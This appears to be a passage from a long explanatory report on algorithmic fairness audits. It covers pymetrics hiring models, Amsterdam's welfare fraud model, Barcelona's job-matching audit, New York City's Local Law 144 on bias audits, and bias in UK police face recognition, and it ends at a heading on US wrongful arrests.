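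Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that the amount of bias surprised her because she had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice. The team doesn't yet know the cause, according to Stanford University (2026). A mismatch between the bias group and real applicants is a plausible explanation, but there are others. Employers could ask for changes to the standard process, and the records include models from before and after the audit. Pymetrics may also have failed to retest some models, or been slow to replace models after finding a problem.

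The figures have other limits. Bommasani and colleagues think the numbers underestimate the problem, because most applicants did not state their race and the test covered only positions where at least 30 did. That is reasonable for the number of affected applications, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who stated their race differ from those who didn't. The applicants also came from many countries. Only 16% gave the United States as their home, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London, so many of the decisions may not fall under the American rule used in the study.

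Bommasani and colleagues also treat "not recommended" as a rejection, which is probably close to the truth, since positions averaged 2,404 applications each and few employers would read them all. But they did not see whom employers interviewed or hired, and had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job. The results are strong evidence that the company's correction did not reliably produce the ratios it promised. They don't show that the models broke the law, or that a fairer model would have worked equally well.

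### How pooled figures hide a gap

Suppose one job selects 60 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 White ones, and a second job does the reverse:

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 1.50 |
| Second job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

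Both jobs fail the test, but the pooled ratio is perfect. The first job's ratio exceeds 1 because White applicants are the comparison group throughout; the impact ratio for White applicants in that job is 0.67. The first job's preference for Black applicants doesn't help a Black applicant rejected from the second, especially if the first job pays less.

In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana gave a similar explanation. She described a model that over-selects a group for warehouse jobs and under-selects it for finance jobs, and said this was roughly the pattern the team had found. The table of results suggests that there was also a simpler cause. Only four positions had adverse impact on White applicants, so large gaps in opposite directions can't have cancelled out very often.

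An average can hide large disparities in a few positions even if no position favours Black applicants. Suppose employers select 54 of 100 Black applicants and 58 of 100 White ones for each of nine jobs. For a tenth job, they select 30 and 60, a ratio of 0.50. Across all ten jobs, they select 51.6% of Black applicants and 58.2% of White ones, a ratio of 0.89, which is almost the same as the real pooled figure of 0.90.

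Pooling results across jobs can also make a fair process look biased. Suppose an employer selects 80% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, regardless of race. If 80 of 100 White applicants choose the first job and 80 of 100 Black applicants choose the second, and the rest choose the other job, the pooled selection rates are 68% and 32%. The ratio is 0.47, although both groups have the same selection rate within each job. The employer could fairly object to an audit that reported only that ratio.

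Testing every position separately also has a drawback, because some will fail by chance. Initially, 136 of the 772 positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues then applied a standard correction designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged, which left 82. Chance may still account for about four of those, but it cannot explain the rest.

### Rejected again and again

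A model that passes the four-fifths rule can still reject the same people as the vendor's other models. The vendor pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, so someone who applied to four employers in that time was judged on the same results each time. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model, so an applicant who failed at one would also fail at the other.

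On average, pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of applications. If decisions at that rate were independent, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would receive no recommendation. The actual figure was 10%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, and still found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce. In the large résumé experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, by contrast, the number of candidates who heard nothing from any employer was close to the number expected from independent decisions.

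The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 past applicants through 495 of its models. Each applicant would have received at least 52 recommendations, so nobody was unacceptable to all employers. But people can't apply for every job, and when the simulation limited them to jobs that similar applicants had applied for, they needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

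The finding affects few people in these data, because 84% of applicants applied only once. Only 522 applied for exactly ten positions, and about 21 of them (4%) were never recommended. Repeated rejection also isn't necessarily unfair. If four employers need the same skill and measure it accurately, the same people should fail all four tests. The study doesn't show whether the people whom pymetrics kept rejecting would have been good employees. But a fairness metric that compares groups for one job would not detect repeated rejection, and a developer who corrected each model separately could leave it in place.

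### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam took more precautions than most governments before using an algorithm on welfare applicants. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, reported on the case in 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to choose which applications its staff should investigate for mistakes or fraud. Its developers trained it on past investigations and left out nationality, sex and obvious proxies such as postcodes.

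Tests nevertheless showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The developers reweighted the training data by nationality, and the gap shrank. In 2023 the city piloted the corrected model on real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more often than men. Smart Check was also no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and Amsterdam abandoned it.

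A correction can reverse a bias if new applicants differ from those in the training data. Suppose the original model wrongly flags 30% of non-Dutch applicants and 20% of Dutch applicants in the training data, and the correction closes the gap by lowering the non-Dutch rate by ten percentage points. If the original model would have wrongly flagged 20% of both groups among new applicants, the corrected model wrongly flags 10% of non-Dutch applicants and 20% of Dutch ones. Reweighting is less mechanical, but developers still set the weights from old data.

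Amsterdam had particular reason to expect such a difference because its model was trained on people caseworkers had already chosen to investigate, but then had to score everyone who applied. Chance may also have contributed, since a short pilot produces few wrongly flagged people in each group.

The outcome gives some support to technical remedies, because the city measured errors among real applicants, saw that the correction had not held, and stopped before putting the model into routine use. If it had relied on the earlier test, it would have gone ahead. But the pilot also tested whether Smart Check was useful, which no fairness metric would have shown. The poor result would have been a good reason to stop even if the errors had been equal.

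### An audit of a whole hiring process

In *Applied and Filtered*, the auditor Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022 at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. Software is only one step in the agency's process. An employer sends the agency a vacancy, a staff member turns it into search terms, and a commercial platform called TalentClue returns matching profiles. The staff member then uses those profiles to draw up a shortlist for the employer.

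Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An audit that looked only at those two figures would have found nothing wrong. The shortlists looked different once Galdón-Clavell divided the vacancies by pay and hours:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
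| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

There was no significant gap for salaries below €15,000. Among people aged 46 to 55, 10.4% of women reached a shortlist, compared with 13.3% of men. Even within the same industry, the agency usually matched women to vacancies with lower minimum salaries than those it matched men to. The records included no one aged 55 or over, a group that makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce, although a fault in the data could explain that.

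The audit can't show who or what caused these gaps. TalentClue kept its matching method secret from both the agency and the auditor. Staff could filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did, or which search terms they used. The data also lacked candidates' skills and experience. Galdón-Clavell argues that preferences can't explain the gap in full-time work because staff chose the matches, but staff may have been responding to experience or availability that the data don't show. Because the same candidate can appear in many pairings, the significance tests probably make the results look more certain than they are.

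The gap between men and women in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although the audit found no record of any deliberate change to the system. The share of all candidates shortlisted fell from about 18% to 9% over the same period, so some of the narrowing may reflect lower rates for everyone. Either way, audits in 2017 and 2022 would have described quite different systems. Galdón-Clavell concludes that agencies should monitor outcomes continuously. Her auditing firm would profit from that advice, but the figures support it.

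### Failed correction or faulty measurement?

The Barcelona audit provides little evidence about whether corrections work, because nobody is known to have made one. It shows that a single overall figure can miss gaps at particular stages and pay levels. The pymetrics case mostly illustrates the same problem. The company tested its models on a reference group and published reassuring figures that combined many jobs, although American guidelines and its own instructions called for testing each job separately. Amsterdam provides the best evidence that a correction can fail even when the right thing is measured, since the city checked errors among the people the model would affect.

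Vendors can keep their methods and test them on each job's applicants if the measurement was at fault. But if the corrections don't carry over to new people, better testing will mainly show how often they fail.

For pymetrics, a researcher could start with the 82 positions that showed adverse impact on Black applicants and look up each model's result on the original bias group. A ratio of 0.90 in that group and 0.70 among applicants would show that the company had tested the wrong people. The researcher could then search for a new model, using the first half of a position's applicants as the test group, and try it on the second half. If the new model passed and still identified good employees, the method itself would be sound. If the gap returned, the correction would not have carried over even between people applying for the same job. If no model could pass without losing its ability to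 predict performance, the cause would be the games or real differences between applicants, and adjusting the model would not remove it.

Much of this test was feasible, because Pymetrics stored the game results and could rerun its old models, as the simulation showed. The missing data are records of how the people hired performed, which employers hold.

Amsterdam could have learned more by running the original and corrected models on the same new applications. If the original still wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants while the corrected model wrongly flagged more Dutch ones, the reweighting had overcorrected. If both wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants, the people applying had changed and the correction had made an existing gap worse. The city would also have needed to investigate a random sample of applications that neither model flagged, to learn how many mistakes both had missed.

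## Do compulsory bias audits work? New York City's hiring law

Pymetrics and Amsterdam chose to test their models for bias, but such tests have been compulsory for employers in New York City, at least on paper, since July 2023. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021, forbids employers to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to make companies commission and publish bias audits of commercial products. It is therefore the best available test of whether compulsory audits work, although it lacks several of the conditions that their advocates set.

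### What the law requires

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool and what the tool assesses. The summary must give selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It must also include the number of applicants the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 a day for later offences.

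The audit law sets no minimum impact ratio. The city's guidance says that employers need not act on an audit's result, as JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes. If a tool recommends 50% of White applicants and 10% of Black ones, the employer complies with the audit law by publishing the ratio of 0.2. The employer may still be breaking discrimination law, but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the audit law, sends discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights, according to a presentation that DCWP gave to auditors. The audit law is a disclosure rule, so it can reduce bias only if someone finds the figures, understands them and acts on them.

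### A narrow definition

The statute covers any tool that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which could describe much screening software, but the city's rules interpret the phrase more narrowly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. So an employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight needs an audit if two interviews count for 30% each, but not if a single interview counts for 60%, although the software has just as much influence in both cases.

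Groves and colleagues studied the public comments on the draft rules and found that industry lobbying had influenced both the definition of a covered tool and the decision to leave out disability, pregnancy and age, all long-standing grounds of discrimination in hiring. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), summarises their findings. Data & Society, in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, had instead asked for rules that gave job seekers more protection. The computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich had advised the city to make auditors also report how well a tool works, but the audit summaries need not include any evidence that a tool picks good employees. In January 2023, HR Brew's *NYC’s bill to regulate automated hiring software faces challenges* reported fears that the law's limited scope would weaken it.

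### Why so few audits appeared

The city keeps no public register of audits, so Wright and colleagues had to search employers' websites. They found 13 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, scattered across different parts of the sites. An employer with no published audit might not use a covered tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, because employers judge for themselves whether the law applies to them. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

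Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, spending hundreds of hours over more than a year. They found 44 reports published by early November 2024, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry survey found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applications, but not all such software ranks people and not every large company hires in New York, so comparing the two figures exaggerates how many reports are missing.

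Employers also seem to have been lax about the yearly deadline. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports for 2023. Some employers or auditors overwrote the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address.

### What the published audits contain

Of the 116 audits, 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In the smaller study by Wright and colleagues, 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. Both findings can be true because each audit reports many ratios. Two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and their 14 combinations make 23. If an audit had 20 ratios, and each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the audit would have a 56% chance of containing at least one low ratio.

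The 53% therefore doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate. The low ratios appeared only where auditors compared racial groups or combinations of race and sex, never where they compared all men with all women. Some of these groups were very small, so chance probably explains some of the low ratios. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths that of a White group, and the rest showed no clear pattern. The audits also don't represent hiring software in general, because employers that expected bad results had an incentive to decide that the law did not apply to them.

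Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the law permits when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. In some cases the auditor invented applicants' scores with a random-number function in Python, and in others every group had exactly the same selection rate. Random numbers do not favour any group, so an audit based on them would look reassuring no matter how the tool treated real people.

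Audits of real records can be hard to interpret too. The law lets auditors pool data from different employers and kinds of job, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools with some identical figures, and Gerchick and colleagues think these probably came from the same analyses. Pooling can also conceal a gap in a single job, as it did at pymetrics. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not tell what job the tool was for.

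The required formula causes a further problem when a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no recommendations. The auditor has to compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25. Before the law took effect, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) showed in *Local Law 144* that both the median test and an earlier draft's comparison of average scores can underestimate bias in this way. They worked for Holistic AI, which later conducted the audits in a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found.

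### How much could missing data hide?

In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. In several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Auditors have to disclose the number but can otherwise leave these people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far the true selection rate of a group could be from the published one:

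selected ÷ (known + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (known + unknown)

Here "known" is the number of applicants the auditor knows belong to the group, "selected" is how many of them the tool selected, and "unknown" is the number of applicants whose group is missing from the data.

Suppose an auditor knows of 50 Black applicants, 25 of whom the tool selected, and there are 30 more applicants of unknown race. The published selection rate for Black applicants is 50%. If all 30 were Black, the true rate could be as low as 31% (25 ÷ 80) if the tool rejected them all, or as high as 69% (55 ÷ 80) if it selected them all. If the tool selected 60% of White applicants, the published impact ratio would be 0.83, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.52 to 1.15.

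Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges wherever an audit gave the number of people with missing data, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They present this figure as an illustration, because the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. They doubt this assumption too, because people who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it.

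Auditors could narrow the range by publishing how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, which the law does not require. Suppose it selected 15 of the 30. The lowest possible rate for Black applicants would then be 25 ÷ 65, or 38%, if all 15 of the rejected people were Black and none of the selected ones were. The highest would be 40 ÷ 65, or 62%. The impact ratio would lie between 0.64 and 1.03, a range more than a third narrower than before.

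### Enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, one of the busiest auditors under the law.) DCWP had used neither its formal workbook for such reviews nor the help available from the city's technology office.

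DCWP took the 32 companies from lists of published audits that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The review therefore could not catch any employer that had ignored the law completely. To find those employers, the department relied on complaints, and it received very few. When the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

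DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. The first claim is weak because the department had hardly looked for violations. DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found.

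DCWP's enforcement became more aggressive after Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists the early results, which include a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms and a judgment against an employment agency with over $2.2 million in penalties. None of the listed cases concerned bias audits. DCWP (2026) announced in February that it had sent compliance notices to more than 270 employment agencies in a week, as part of a campaign against illegal fees.

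In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still wrote of "enforcement gaps" under Local Law 144. Levine said in the autumn that the city would regulate AI partly by enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. DCWP has since gained money, staff and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies in November to list their hiring tools. No fine under the audit law appears to have been made public.

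The chance of being caught matters more than the size of the fines. An employer that broke the law every day for a year could in principle owe more than $500,000. But if it thinks it has a 1% chance of being caught, its expected fine is only about $5,000, and publishing a bad ratio might cost it far more in a lawsuit.

### How an audit can comply and still say little

The rules leave many decisions to the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules do not specify whether to test the tool alone, the whole hiring process or some part of it. The rules also leave open how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

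A company can exploit this freedom without falsifying anything, by choosing the data or the model that gives the best-looking result. Researchers call this "discrimination-hacking", by analogy with scientists who try one analysis after another until something is statistically significant. Suppose a tool's true impact ratio is slightly below 0.8, but by chance it has a 30% probability of scoring above 0.8 in any one three-month batch of applicants. A company that can choose among five batches has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding at least one above 0.8. Publishing that batch's ratio would mislead readers about the tool, even though the figure is accurate for the batch.

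Companies can also describe an audit in misleading terms. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit relied entirely on test data and displayed every result in green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. The law sets no pass mark, so such a verdict depends on the standard the auditor adopts.

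Even a careful audit can go out of date without the employer changing anything, because many companies now build tools on language models that providers such as OpenAI run and update. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated the same audit over 13 months, sending 248,400 requests to models from five providers. The models had to decide whether, and how much, to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the four models tested in September 2025 and withdrawn a third from the service used for the audit. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly.

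The general direction of the bias stayed the same, but the measurements of it went out of date. Every model gave more money to founders from elite universities in every round. However, this advantage shrank to about four-fifths of its original size in the one model that was not replaced, and it differed in size and form in the replacements for the others. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, but gave less than they had promised in both cases that Facchini could check.

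Facchini did not test hiring decisions, and the most consistent bias concerned education rather than race or sex, so these figures can't be applied directly to New York. The timing problem does apply, however. If an employer audits its tool in January and the provider replaces the underlying model in March, the employer can keep displaying the January results until the next January, and may not know that the model has changed. An employer can avoid this by running a downloaded model on its own computers, because it then decides when to update.

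### The same problem in DNA analysis

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, the study of DNA software, found difficulties similar to New York's in forensic science, where laboratories have a formal national standard. Inexperience in the young field of bias auditing may therefore not fully explain New York's difficulties. The software calculates how strongly a DNA sample from a crime scene points to a particular person. Each laboratory has to test it before using it in real cases, and the study treats those tests as audits. It compared five published reports with the standard, ASB 018, and judged that all five could count as compliant.

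The standard's creators wanted laboratories to find the point at which the software fails, for example on mixtures of DNA from too many people, and to stop using it beyond that point. The five reports did not describe errors as failures and set no such limits. They also left out details that outsiders would need to check their claims. The standard allowed this because its instructions to "address" or "consider" certain factors did not specify what testing would be enough.

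Such limits can protect defendants. In two federal cases, *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range in which the laboratory had shown that the software worked. But in *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court treated compliance with the standard as a reason to admit the evidence. A judge who takes compliance as proof of quality may be relying on an audit that did not include tests for the software's limits.

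The New York rules specify arithmetic much more exactly than ASB 018 does, but both allow inadequate assessments. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio to two decimal places from unsuitable data, and a laboratory can consider every factor listed in ASB 018 without testing it properly. Neither requires anyone to stop using the software after a poor result.

### Weak law or weak remedy?

Most of what went wrong in New York follows from choices that legislators and officials could reverse. They let employers decide whether the law covered them, allowed pooled and invented data, required audits to use the median score as a threshold, which few employers do, and did little to find offenders. DCWP's campaign against employment agencies suggests it can check hundreds of businesses quickly when it wants to. Even this weak law led dozens of organisations to publish figures that companies rarely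 release voluntarily, and many of those figures were unflattering.

Other problems would remain even if the law were better drafted. Applicants can refuse to state their race, a small employer may never have enough applicants for a reliable ratio, and a provider can change a model the day after an audit. The DNA study is a further warning, because the standard it examined came out of a formal process meant to keep vested interests from dominating it. Still, the study's main criticism is of vague wording, which better drafting could correct. The evidence so far counts heavily against this law but much less against compulsory audits in general, since no one has yet tried a strict version.

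Researchers and auditors have proposed many repairs. *Auditing the Audits* alone makes ten recommendations. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by a team that has audited tools under the law, would have auditors examine how a company manages bias and what risks it has identified, as well as the ratios. The main proposals are these:

| Weakness | Proposed repair | Source |
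|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether the law applies | Register an audit with the city before using a covered tool, with visible penalties for those who don't | Gerchick and colleagues |
| Audits are hard to find and employers overwrite them | A public website holding every audit, old and new, in a standard format | Gerchick and colleagues |
| Pooled data and the median hide gaps | Explain where the data came from and measure gaps at the thresholds employers use | Gerchick and colleagues |
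| Race or sex is missing | Publish results for the unknown group and the range of possible ratios | Gerchick and colleagues |
| Auditors invent their own pass marks | Published rules for reaching a verdict | Gerchick and colleagues |
| Ratios say nothing about how a company responds | Audit its governance and its assessment of risks | *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* |
| Providers change models after the audit | Record the model version with every response, and audit again after a change | Facchini |
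| Vague wording permits token tests | State who must do what, and the minimum testing required | *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* |

Gerchick and colleagues concede that their recommendations would probably not be enough even if a legislature adopted all of them. Some would also be expensive. Requiring a new audit after every change of model could mean several audits a year, and small employers might respond by buying whichever tool their vendor had already audited.

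DCWP could find out now why so few employers have published audits. It could pick 100 large employers at random from those with no published audit and demand a list of the software they use in hiring and how much weight they give it. If nearly all of them use no tool the law covers, the shortage of audits is mostly innocent, or the law's definition is too narrow. If many do use one, those employers have been ignoring the law.

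Testing whether audits themselves are at fault would require a stricter law elsewhere. Suppose one state adopted the repairs in the table, a similar state did not, and researchers tracked which applicants employers selected in each. If employers in the first state replaced tools with low ratios, and the gaps between groups then narrowed more than in the second, it would be hard to argue that compulsory audits are useless. If almost every employer registered a sound audit, the state fined the rest, and the gaps stayed the same, a weak statute could no longer explain the failure. National companies might change a tool in both states at once, so the fairest comparison would be between employers that hire in only one state.

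## Does the harm come from the algorithm or from its use? Evidence from policing

New York's bias audits cover what a hiring tool recommends, but not what the employer then does. The human decision matters even more in policing, because a face match or risk score harms someone only when an officer or judge acts on it. The best-documented case is in Britain, where the government published a test of the police's face recognition software and journalists obtained documents showing what police chiefs had done about the results.

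### A biased search of 19 million photographs

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, often from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photographs. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and returns the photographs that score above a threshold. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software, which Cognitec makes. The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the Police Cadets, and about 180,000 custody photographs split equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. The collection included another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others, where any face the software returned was therefore wrong.

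With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so it was almost equally good at finding people of every group. The bias appeared in searches for people who were not in the database. At a threshold of 0.8, these searches returned a wrong face 5.5% of the time for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for White people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

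| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong face returned, all groups | Wrong face returned, Black women | Wrong face returned, White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

The figure for White women at a threshold of 0.8 probably comes from a single false match in about 800 searches. The widely reported claim that errors were almost 100 times as common for Black women is therefore imprecise, though the gap between White people and the other two groups is much too large to be chance. The table also shows that raising the threshold to 0.85 removes most of the false matches and lowers the rate of correct matches by only 1.6 percentage points.

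Police chiefs tried a correction of this kind. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced it. The share of searches producing a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

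### What did the police lose?

Losing three-quarters of the possible matches seems hard to reconcile with the small loss in the laboratory. Picture quality may explain the difference. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, whereas even the right person can get a low score from a blurred CCTV image. If so, the higher threshold made the police miss some real suspects, and the victims in those cases had a legitimate interest in the old setting.

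Another reason may be that many of the lost matches were wrong. The police database holds 19 million photographs, compared with 180,000 in the test collection, so the software has far more chances to find a lookalike. If every photograph had the same small, independent chance of a false match, a setting that returned wrong faces in 2.7% of test searches would do so in about 94% of police searches. The real increase is probably smaller, because some faces produce many more false matches than others.

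Scottish figures also suggest that a possible match is often of little use. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found evidence of only 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 searches (2%), which included searches of a database of child abuse images. The English figures may be based on a different way of counting matches.

The police could settle this by rerunning searches from solved cases at both thresholds and counting how many culprits the higher one missed. Without that count, the fall from 56% to 14% shows that officers received fewer names, but not how many useful ones they lost.

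### The Home Office's answer

The Home Office said in December 2025 that the software was more likely to return wrong faces for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police used. But the Home Office did say that, at the police's setting, the software found the right person in over 99% of test searches for people in the collection. In the published results, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the bias was plain.

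The department's main defence was that people check every match. A trained operator looks at the faces, an investigating officer reviews the operator's choice, and police must then seek other evidence. The number of people wrongly investigated therefore depends on two kinds of error:

people wrongly investigated = searches for people not in the database × share returning a wrong face × share of those that reviewers accept

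Suppose police search for 1,000 Black women and 1,000 White women, none of whom are in the database. At the test's error rates for a threshold of 0.8, the software returns wrong faces in 99 of the searches for Black women and one of the searches for White women. If reviewers wrongly accept a tenth of these matches, about ten Black women and, on average, 0.1 White women come under investigation. The reviewers prevent nine-tenths of the mistakes but leave the ratio the same. They could also increase it, since people tend to be worse at distinguishing faces of other races.

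At the Home Office's request, the police inspectorate examined, among other things, how well reviewers do this in practice, and published its inspection in November 2026. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports that some officers relied too much on possible matches without enough other checks. Police did not always log their searches, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why. The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. In 2025 the inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches before closing a case, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

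By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody knows how many people they questioned by mistake. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee the police, said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design". The Guardian reported that in January 2026 Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, from Southampton, over a burglary in Milton Keynes that he had not committed. The force said its officers had compared the images themselves after a face match. If so, the software made an error and the officers failed to catch it.

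### Would a better algorithm be enough?

The replacement algorithm comes from the company Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) says it can search accurately at settings where errors do not differ significantly between groups. It was due to be in operation in 2026, but in November the Home Office promised it to forces from 2027 and called it "without bias" in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). That claim goes further than the test result, which applies only to certain settings. Police can still change the settings as a matter of operational policy, so they could again choose ones that produce more leads but also more bias.

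A fairer algorithm also would not change whom the police search for or whose photographs they keep. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would appear as the top wrong match if police searches followed the pattern of arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would account for 1% of searches but 9% of wrong matches, and white men for 69% of searches but 29% of wrong matches. If police searched for each group equally often, Black women's share of wrong matches would rise to 37%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias, although both matter here.

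The database includes people who should not be in it, because police still hold custody photographs that the High Court ruled in 2012 were unlawful to keep. Computer Weekly cites estimates ranging from hundreds of thousands to several million such photographs. A more accurate search would be less likely to falsely match one of these people, but police would still be searching their photographs.

Better software also does not ensure that anyone outside the police learns of a problem. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, heard about the bias more than a year after police chiefs did. ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with them. The laboratory's test was independent and thorough, so the failure was in what happened to its results.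 Essex Police, by contrast, paused its use of live face recognition, which scans passers-by, after finding possible accuracy and bias risks, according to ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

The government's November proposals would address some of these weaknesses by requiring independent bias tests and creating a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the watchdog would monitor compliance across law enforcement and other public bodies. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who would decide whether a technology was effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. By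 mid-November, the government had not put the bill before Parliament.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

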